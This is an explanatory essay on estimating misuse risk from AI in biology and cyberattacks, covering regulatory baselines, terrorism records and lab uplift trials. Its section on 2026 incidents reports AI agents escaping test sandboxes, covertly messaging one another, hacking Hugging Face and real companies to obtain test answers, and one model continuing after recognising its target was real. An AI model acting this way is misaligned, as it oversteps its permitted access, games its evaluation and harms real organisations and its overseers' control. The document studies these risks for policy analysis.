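# Estimating the risk of AI-enabled biological and cyber catastrophe from misuse

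## What a misuse baseline is

A misuse baseline is an estimate of how likely it is that someone will use AI to cause a catastrophe in a given year, before any change in policy. Analysts worry most about biological catastrophes, such as a deliberate epidemic, and cyber catastrophes, such as an attack that cuts off a region's electricity. A regulator who wants to restrict AI models, or to make developers test them, needs this estimate early, because anyone weighing the rule will ask how likely the harm it would prevent is.

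Much public argument about AI risk turns on overall probabilities of AI catastrophe, single figures that lump together every way in which AI might go badly wrong. Analysts of misuse begin with something narrower. They look up how often people have carried out attacks of a certain size, and they adjust that rate by how much AI helps attackers, as far as anyone has measured it. (An agency that cannot pin down the probability may turn to breakeven analysis, a calculation of how much risk a rule must remove for its benefits to equal its costs.)

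### Misuse, misalignment and the cases in between

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Misalignment is harm from an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. A baseline has to separate the two because decades of criminal and terrorist attacks can inform estimates of misuse, while AI systems capable of doing serious damage unprompted are too new to have a comparable record.

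A person who asks a model to plan an attack, gets a usable plan and carries it out has clearly misused the model, even if the developer's terms forbade it or the person lied about the purpose. If the model refuses and the person gives up, they attempted misuse but caused no harm, so attempts and successes need separate counts.

At the other end are the events of 2026 in which AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own by running code and using tools, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. No one involved intended harm. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. It had meant the agents to work separately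 and offline, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet through that server, and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers over several days.

The agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they had wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check how they got it. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, which fits the definition above well.

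Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them with access. The models went looking for fictional targets and treated real companies as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, they reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model put malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

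Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident database, likewise describes them as a malfunction. That description fits the newest model, which stopped on its own once it worked out that its target was real. But Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised in its written reasoning in all four of its runs that the company was real and carried on anyway, so those runs are much closer to misalignment. The rest look like accidents, in which a system did what its operators asked in a place where they never meant it to act, and accidents fall outside both definitions.

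More cases came out in August. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported same-day disclosures by OpenAI and the British government's AI safety lab that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, described a British evaluation in which agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

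These incidents involved no malicious user, so they don't belong in a count of misuse. But they do bear on how much AI could help one, because they are direct evidence of what recent models can do to real companies when the usual safeguards are off. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour, so a criminal with an ordinary account would presumably have got less help from them. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and a developer has little control over a model that people run on their own machines.

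Cases between the two ends are harder to classify. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to steal one firm's customer records, and the agent, after making no progress, breaks into several suppliers and knocks a hospital offline in the process. The theft is misuse, but the hospital outage is misalignment by the definitions above because nobody intended it. This hypothetical is plausible. In OpenAI's account, some agents turned to riskier methods when their tasks proved impossible, and some took on goals that other agents had passed to them.

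A workable convention is to count the whole event once, as misuse, since it would not have happened without the criminal, and to record the unplanned damage separately. Counting the whole event also keeps the estimate comparable with the historical record, which generally gives an attack's full toll whether or not the attacker planned all of it. The separate record still matters to regulators because a rule that kept the criminal from using the agent would prevent both harms, while a rule that made agents stay within their instructions would prevent the harm to the hospital but not the theft of the records.

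### Two meanings of "baseline"

Forecasters usually use "baseline" to mean the pre-AI rate, which is how often an event happens per year when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. Regulators use it to mean the no-rule baseline, which is the yearly risk expected if the government does not adopt the proposed rule. The no-rule baseline already includes the effects of the help attackers get from current AI systems, developers' existing safeguards, and models that anyone can download.

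In the United States, regulators take their definition of a baseline from Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis for federal agencies. It is issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking. The Circular has changed twice in recent years, but the definition has been stable. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the original 2003 text with the draft of a 2023 revision and found that both use a "no-action" baseline, meaning the world without the regulation.

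The 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4 is in force. OMB finished revising the Circular in November 2023, and the new text applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). On 31 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the Circular of 17 September 2003, which OMB did in February. Cordes (2026), an economist who peer-reviewed the 2023 draft, confirms the return to the 2003 text in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* and thinks that text is still useful but could be improved. Agencies still write baselines routinely. For example, the first chapter of EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), on oil and gas wells, has a section on the baseline.

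The reversal does change the estimated value of a rule on AI misuse. The discount rate sets how much less future benefits count than present ones. Cordes gives the 2003 default as 7% a year and the rate in the 2023 draft as 1.7%. A loss avoided ten years from now keeps about half its value at 7% and about 84% at 1.7%.

Suppose a law requires developers to keep the misuse filters they already run. The filters look valuable when measured against the pre-AI rate, because AI without them would raise the risk. But the law's benefit against the no-rule baseline is close to zero, because developers would have kept the filters anyway. If competition would have led some developers to drop their filters, the baseline should include those losses, and preventing them counts as a benefit of the law. The analyst therefore has to forecast what companies would do without the law, and that forecast can matter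 as much as the count of past attacks.

### The arithmetic

Two formulas do most of the work:

risk with AI = pre-AI rate × risk multiplier

expected annual loss = yearly probability × average harm

The risk multiplier is the factor by which AI multiplies the yearly probability of, or expected loss from, a catastrophe. A multiplier of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Defenders use AI too, so the net multiplier could in principle be below 1.

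As an invented example, suppose a type of attack had a 0.2% chance of happening in any year before AI, or once in 500 years on average, and AI triples that chance to 0.6%. If the tripling reflects today's models, including downloadable ones, and today's safeguards, then 0.6% is also the no-rule baseline. If the average attack of this type kills 50,000 people, AI raises the expected annual loss from 100 deaths to 300.

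A rule on AI cannot reduce the original 0.2%, because those attackers never needed AI. At most it can remove the 0.4 percentage points that AI added, and in practice it will remove less. Suppose 0.1 of those points comes from models that people have already downloaded, which no new rule can recall. The rule can then affect only the other 0.3 points, and if it prevents two-thirds of that, the risk falls by 0.2 points.

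| | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI rate | 0.2% | 100 |
| No-rule baseline | 0.6% | 300 |
| With the rule | 0.4% | 200 |

The rule saves 100 expected lives a year, but an analyst who treated the whole no-rule baseline as preventable would claim it saves 300. Confusing the two baselines can also inflate the risk estimate. Someone who mistook 0.6% for a pre-AI rate and multiplied it by three again would get 1.8%, counting AI's help twice. This is a hazard with recent data, since any record of attacks that runs into the 2020s may already include some by people who had help from AI.

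A few very large attacks can account for most of the expected deaths. Imagine 100 catastrophes of this type, of which 95 kill 10,000 people each and five kill 810,000 each. The average is 50,000, as in the example, yet the five largest account for 81% of the deaths. A rule that prevented only the smaller attacks would reduce the expected loss by at most 19%. AI might make attacks deadlier as well as more frequent. If it tripled the probability and raised the average toll by half, the multiplier would be 3 for probability and 4.5 for expected loss, so anyone estimating a multiplier has to specify which one they mean.

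Yearly figures also look smaller than they are. A risk of 0.6% a year, held constant, comes to about 5.8% over a decade.

### Why task uplift is not the risk multiplier

The multiplier is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Researchers can't run experiments on catastrophes, so they measure task uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet alone. Task uplift can't simply be used as the multiplier, because doubling success at a task that an attacker must complete does not necessarily double the risk.

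An attack succeeds only if the attacker gets through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Doubling the chance at one stage doubles the overall chance if the chances at the other stages stay the same. But the extra people who now pass that stage will often be less likely than others to pass the rest, and then the overall chance will less than double.

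In another invented example, 100 would-be attackers, ten of them skilled, must first plan an attack and then carry it out. Without AI, 20 of them produce a workable plan, including all ten skilled people. Only the skilled people have the practical ability to carry out the attack, and half of them manage it, so five attacks succeed. If everybody gets an AI model that doubles success at planning, 40 people produce a workable plan, but the 20 additional people are all unskilled and fail at the second stage. Five attacks still succeed, so the task uplift is 2 but the risk multiplier is 1.

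Task uplift can also understate the increase in risk. If AI raises the chance of success by half at each of three stages, and the people who gain at one stage are no worse than others at the next, the overall chance of success rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or nearly 3.4. If easier attacks also tempt twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks rises by a factor of nearly 7, though no test of a single stage would have shown an uplift above 1.5. Estimating risk from task uplift therefore requires a model of the whole attack and some evidence about who attempts one.

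### Why every estimate needs an endpoint

An endpoint is the size and kind of harm that counts as a catastrophe in a given estimate. Probabilities fall steeply as the endpoint rises. One analyst might put the annual chance of a biological attack that kills at least ten people at 5%, and another might put the annual chance of one that kills at least a million at 0.01%. The two analysts may agree on both probabilities, but their figures would look like a 500-fold disagreement if quoted without the endpoints.

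The multiplier also depends on the endpoint. AI that helps beginners might substantially increase the number of small attacks but leave the number of the largest ones, which require more skill and money, almost unchanged. Or it might mainly help capable groups carry out larger attacks. A multiplier estimated for one endpoint therefore cannot simply be applied to another.

The definition of a misuse baseline should also include the geographic area it covers. Cordes explains that under the 2003 Circular, the analysis should focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, and agencies report effects abroad separately. The 2023 draft was more willing to count global effects. If an engineered outbreak killed 50,000 people worldwide in proportion to population, roughly 2,000 of them would be in the United States. The main analysis for a US rule under the 2003 Circular would count only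 those 2,000 deaths, while a forecaster would probably report all 50,000.

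## The record of biological attacks and attempts

Any estimate of the pre-AI rate of biological catastrophe has to start from a short list of attacks, most of which killed nobody. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon poisoned customers at local restaurants, hoping to keep voters away from a county election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed none. Health officials first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant staff. The poisoning was exposed about a year later, when the commune's leaders turned on one another.

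Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons to bring about human extinction, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. After its biological programme failed repeatedly, the cult turned to sarin, a chemical agent, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

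In 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI's eventual suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, an expert carried out the deadliest of the biological attacks described here, and AI would presumably add least to the abilities of someone like him.

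### How many cases there are

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001) catalogues the illicit use of biological agents in the 20th century. Righetti draws from it 14 cases in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon. In eight of them, the terrorists acquired one. He considers this 57% success rate too high, partly because successes are easier to observe than failures. *The History of Biological Weapons Use* (Carus, 2015) took a closer look at the older history and concluded that some supposed uses never happened or rest on poor evidence.

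The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database covers terrorist attacks since 1970. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched it for biological agents and found 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The Rajneeshee poisonings account for over 90% of those injuries, and the anthrax letters for more than half of the deaths.

The same consortium keeps a second database, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events. It includes deliberate acts of actual, planned or threatened violence by non-state attackers, and excludes purely criminal cases with no ideological motive. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counted 565 events from 1990 to 2020. Of these, 123 involved biological agents, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. The injury total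 is far below the 806 in the other database mainly because this one starts after 1984. The intended agent in 51 of the 123 biological entries was ricin, a plant poison that does not pass from person to person, and two other agents that don't normally spread between people appear 31 times.

Righetti used a later version of the CBRN database, with 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded less often, in 26 of 130 cases (20%), and individuals seeking biological agents had about the same success rate, at 10 of 48 (21%). He uses these ratios to check one parameter in an attack-chain model of lone attackers. The ratios measure only whether someone obtained a weapon, which is far short of causing mass deaths with it.

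| Source | Period | What counts as a case | Biological cases | Cases a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone | 1970–2019 | Attacks | 33 | 0.7 | 9 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1972–2014 | Bioterrorism incidents, including hoaxes and threats | 42 | 1 | 5 |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Attacks, plots and threats | 123 | 4 | 19 |

The yearly rate of bioterrorism varies sixfold across these lists, largely because they differ in whether they count threats and abandoned plots as cases. A quoted rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the source list is named.

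### What zero epidemics can show

No terrorist attack has caused an epidemic. Righetti's endpoint is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Nobody acting outside a government has come close to causing one, but governments have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, and records of Japanese attacks on China include a regional outbreak with an estimated 30,000 deaths. They roughly estimate the chance of a state attack that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people at 1% a year. A baseline that includes state attackers is therefore above zero, though most of the state cases predate the treaty that bans biological weapons.

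For everyone else, the record shows no epidemics in roughly 50 years, which still tells us something about the risk. If the true risk were 10% a year, the chance of 50 years without an epidemic would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.5%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 6% a year, the chance is just under 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller still. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so they call 6% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of years gives approximately the same bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

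The upper bound leaves open how far below 6% the risk lies. For a single best estimate, an analyst can use a Poisson model, which treats epidemics as events that arrive at random at a constant average rate, and combine it with a prior, a statement of which rates seemed plausible before anyone looked at the record. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for analysts who want to assume as little as possible. In this case it works like adding half an event to the count:

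estimated yearly rate = (0 + 0.5) ÷ 50 = 1%

That 1% is the mean of a very wide distribution, with a median of about 0.45% and a 90% credible interval from 0.004% to 3.8%. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, would add one event to the calculation instead of half an event and double the mean to 2%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of prior, a technical decision unrelated to biology or terrorism.

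The record is also too short to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%. Fifty years without such an epidemic are 61% likely at the higher rate and 99.5% likely at the lower one, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 62 to 38. The difference matters for policy because, if the epidemic would kill a million people, the expected annual loss is 10,000 deaths at 1% and 100 at 0.01%. Waiting for more data won't help much, since ruling out 1% at the same standard of evidence would take about 300 years without such an epidemic.

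A longer record doesn't solve the problem either. Going back a century would halve the upper bound to 3%, but the added decades come from a time when hardly anyone outside a state programme could have attempted such an attack. Counting attempts instead of years has a similar flaw. Applying the rule of three to the 26 successful acquisitions of biological agents in the CBRN database puts the chance of an epidemic per acquisition below roughly 11%. But most of the biological entries involve agents that don't spread and so can't start an epidemic, which makes them poor evidence of the risk from agents that do spread.

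### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

Insurers and hydrologists, who have the same difficulty with rare floods, fit a curve to the smaller floods and use it to estimate how often larger ones will occur. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this for terrorism. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, excluded the 11 September 2001 attack on New York, and used the rest to estimate the probability of at least one attack that large (2,749 or more deaths) over the 40 years. In their main calculations, they fitted curves only to attacks that killed at least ten people, because only the upper end of the distribution matters for the largest attacks. They also repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the estimate depended on which attacks happened to be in the record.

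Clauset and Woodard's main curve was a power law. By their estimate, each tenfold increase in the death toll makes attacks about 25 times rarer. This gave a 30% chance of an attack on the scale of 11 September during the period, with a 90% interval of 20% to 41%. When they used the data to set the death toll above which the curve applies, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to between 18% and 67%. Two other curves that fitted the attacks about as well gave 19% and 11%. When they switched to the Global Terrorism Database, the power-law estimate was 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%.

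These estimates draw on thousands of attacks, and the largest, which killed 2,749 people, was less than six times as deadly as the next largest, which killed about 500. Even so, the highest of the main estimates is about three times the lowest. For chemical and biological weapons alone, Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2.3% chance of at least one attack of that size in 40 years, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. That is about 0.06% a year, but it includes chemical attacks, and 2,749 deaths is far fewer than the epidemics in Righetti's definition would cause.

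The method also assumes that attacks are independent and that their sizes all come from one unchanging distribution. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduces the debate that the journal published alongside the paper, reports that discussants questioned both assumptions. One response, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), objected more broadly to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumptions cannot hold strictly, but argue that they are good enough for estimates covering the whole world over several decades.

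Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the approach to human extinction. They assumed one biological attack a year and a much flatter power law, estimated for chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack with ten times as many deaths is only about three times rarer. This gave an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. They call the model naive and intend it only for order-of-magnitude comparisons. That caution is justified, because the results depend heavily on the assumed attack rate and slope. The same curve gives a 1% annual risk of an attack that kills 10,000 people, but only if every yearly incident is an attack that kills. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents behind the assumption, only one (the anthrax letters) killed anybody. Using a rate of one deadly attack in 43 years lowers the 1% to about 0.02%. Using the steeper slope that Clauset and Woodard found for terrorism in general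 would divide that by about 4,000.

Better data would narrow that range, but an epidemic also grows differently from a bombing. A bomb's death toll is limited by its size and the number of people nearby, while an outbreak's toll depends on how many others each patient infects. Suppose an attacker infects ten people. If each patient infects 0.8 others on average, the outbreak dies out after about 50 cases. If each infects 1.5 others, and nobody takes precautions or has immunity, the disease infects more than half of the population. This modest change in one property turns a local incident into a pandemic, a jump that a smooth curve drawn through small attacks cannot show.

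The recorded attacks offer almost no evidence about where that jump occurs, because most of them involved agents that cannot spread in this way. The extrapolation would also have to reach 10,000 deaths, over 500 times the combined toll of every biological event in the CBRN database. The technique is defensible, with wide error bars, for bombings a few times larger than those on record, but close to guesswork for epidemics. Natural epidemics are a better guide to how many people a deliberate one might kill, and Righetti uses them for that purpose, but they don't indicate how often someone will start one.

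### Unreported plots, waves and small numbers

The databases rely on public reports, and many plots never become public. Righetti gives the example of ricin, for which a Wikipedia list contains about eight US incidents this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year, more than 30 times as many. Police may choose not to publicise a plot they stopped, and US state and local forces have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevented.

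Both figures are uncertain. Outsiders cannot check the experts' guess, and the public list may be incomplete. The CBRN database has 51 ricin events worldwide over 31 years, or 1.6 a year. Tin and colleagues say it probably over-represents countries with well-established news media and misses events where governments restrict reporting.

When failed plots are missing from the record, the number of attempts looks too low and the success rate too high. If, for every individual in the CBRN database who sought a biological agent, nine others tried, failed and never came to public attention, the 48 attempts would become 480. If the ten known successes are the only ones, the success rate would fall from 21% to 2%. The extra attempts and the lower success rate cancel out, so the pre-AI rate of successful attacks would hardly change. The hidden failures matter much more for the risk multiplier, because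 a capable AI model might help these people past the point where they gave up.

An epidemic is much harder to miss than a plot, but people might mistake a deliberate one for a natural one, as Oregon health officials did with the restaurant poisonings. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention a regional anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases for which a deliberate origin is at least feasible. Even the count of zero therefore depends on investigators having been right about the causes of past outbreaks.

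Terrorism also comes in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. In the data that Clauset and Woodard used, deadly attacks worldwide rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They forecast that the chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021 would be 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000.

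Waves of interest in biological weapons also weaken the zero-event calculation, which treats each of the 50 years as an independent test. If interest rises and falls over decades, there have been far fewer than 50 independent tests, and the true uncertainty is wider than the formulas suggest. New waves are hard to predict from events. Righetti observes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda, though one might have expected it to inspire imitators.

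Small counts add further uncertainty, even if every entry is correct. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 12% to 34% for the 10 successes in 48 attempts, and about 33% to 79% for Carus's eight successes in 14 cases. Misclassifying one case in Carus's set shifts the estimate by about seven percentage points.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

AI companies now have records of what people ask their models to do, which the older databases lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which customers used Claude for biological research that could also help someone develop a weapon. All five involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and the company does not assert that any of the scientists meant to cause harm.

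In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project that would have made a virus spread more easily and better able to escape immunity. The scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical support with data analysis and study design. In the third, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how certain viruses evade the immune system, and it proposed an experiment that would have weakened a virus.

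The other two concerned toxins, which do not spread. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep its descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep beginners away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

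Fox Business, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons development* (2026), reported that the company had disrupted "several attempts" at research that could aid weapons development. The article also made clear that Anthropic does not allege any intent to harm, so these cases should not simply be counted as attempted attacks. In three of the five cases, the filters let all or most of the work proceed, and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards.

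Misuse requires intent, which Anthropic could not establish in any of the five cases. None would count under the CBRN database's rules, since nobody planned or threatened violence as far as anyone knows. At least four also had links to state institutions or programmes, which the database largely excludes. Anthropic's report covers the nine months from December 2025 to August 2026, so an analyst who counted all five as attempts would be adding them at a rate of nearly seven a year. That would more than double the four a year in the older record, and the increase would come entirely from a judgment about the scientists' intent. An analyst could instead assign each case a probability of hostile intent. At 2% each, the five would add a tenth of an attempt, but nobody has a good basis for the 2%.

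The cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic picked them as illustrations and they come from a single company. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic does not treat the cases as evidence that Claude is currently bringing a biological attack closer.

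Requiring clearer evidence of intent would skew the count in another way, leaving mainly the people least able to carry out an attack. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones can make each request look like legitimate science. Scientists may also not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive. For now, ambiguous cases like these belong in a separate category, outside the totals for attacks and attempts.

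## How much AI has helped people with biology in controlled studies

Anthropic's records show what people asked its models to do, but measuring how much the answers improved their work requires a comparison group. In a controlled uplift study, researchers assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it, then compare the results. Only one large public study of this kind in biology has taken place in a working laboratory. In most of the others, people answered questions or wrote plans at a computer.

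RAND, an American research institute, ran a red-team study in 2024 in which people planned biological attacks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The two sets of plans were about equally good. The participants had ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to help, so the study may have understated what the models could do. OpenAI's study the same year used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions and involved 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

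Both studies graded written work. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested laboratory work but had only ten participants. The models kept improving, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knew whether such a model would help a beginner do more in a laboratory.

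### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. They could use a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. The staff set goals but gave no instructions, and the stock list included materials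 that nobody needed. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was whether people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling genetic material and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second (the risk ratio) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

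The AI group finished slightly less often, but one more success in that group would have made the two rates almost identical, and two more would have made its rate 1.18 times the other group's.

With numbers this small, the trial could also miss a real benefit. If AI doubled the chance of finishing all three tasks from 5% to 10%, groups of this size would average about four successes without AI and eight with it. By chance, the AI group would still do no better than the other group in about one trial out of seven. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 2, which is roughly a doubling of the success rate when success is this rare.

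The trial's designers had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. The forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also expected much higher rates than the trial produced. The confidence interval still includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the trial was designed to detect. Active Site's conclusion in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that there is "some confidence there was not a large effect", is therefore about right. The result is good evidence against a fourfold improvement in finishing the core tasks and weak evidence against a twofold one.

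### Signs of a modest benefit

More people finished individual tasks than finished all three, so the results for single tasks are more informative. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

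Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after low success rates had made the planned ones uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

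The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Assuming a gain of 1.42 at each task and multiplying the three gains would give almost 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate.

The AI group also got further through the tasks that people did not finish. Hong and colleagues broke the four main tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. For each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people get further. The results for these steps are not independent, because if more people in one group start a task, that group tends to stay ahead at every later step. Still, the pattern suggests that AI helped people get started. Some of them might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

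Several features of the trial limit what it can show about an attacker. The staff supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and the participants never had to join the tasks into a single project. On the other hand, the participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Four in ten of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The trial's two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by leading AI developers), each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

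### Why the beginners failed

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the AI group's notebooks and conversations. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published it in November 2026. It concentrated on the task of assembling genetic material, in which participants had to choose the right components from a list and a method to join them before doing anything by hand. A model could, in principle, get those choices entirely right.

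Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. Many of the 56 had requested several components, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong components and another four had used the right components with the wrong method. These findings weaken the natural conclusion from the original analysis, which was that most people had chosen the right materials but lacked the manual skill to finish.

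That left 29 people with an approach that could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded, or 41%. The outcomes for the whole AI group were as follows:

| Outcome in the assembly task | People (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components or method | 31 |
| Had a workable approach but failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Nearly two-thirds of the people who requested materials and failed had an approach that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. The models often gave incorrect advice in the conversations. Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong answers on this task, and beginners are poorly equipped to spot such errors.

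The 41% is probably an upper estimate of how often the others would have succeeded with better advice. People who chose a workable approach may have been more capable to begin with, and some of those who chose badly would also have made mistakes at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12, so perfect advice on the choice of components and method would at best have roughly doubled success at this one task. It might also have helped some of the 17 who never requested materials.

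Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is a reasonable inference, but it is based on the quality of the models' answers, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The best available measurement of uplift in laboratory work is therefore of models more than a year old.

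### The dispute over hands-on skill

Biosecurity researchers have long taken some comfort from tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. If making a weapon depends on it, a model's written advice can provide only limited help. Rodriguez and colleagues report that some people thought the Active Site result confirmed this view, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough.

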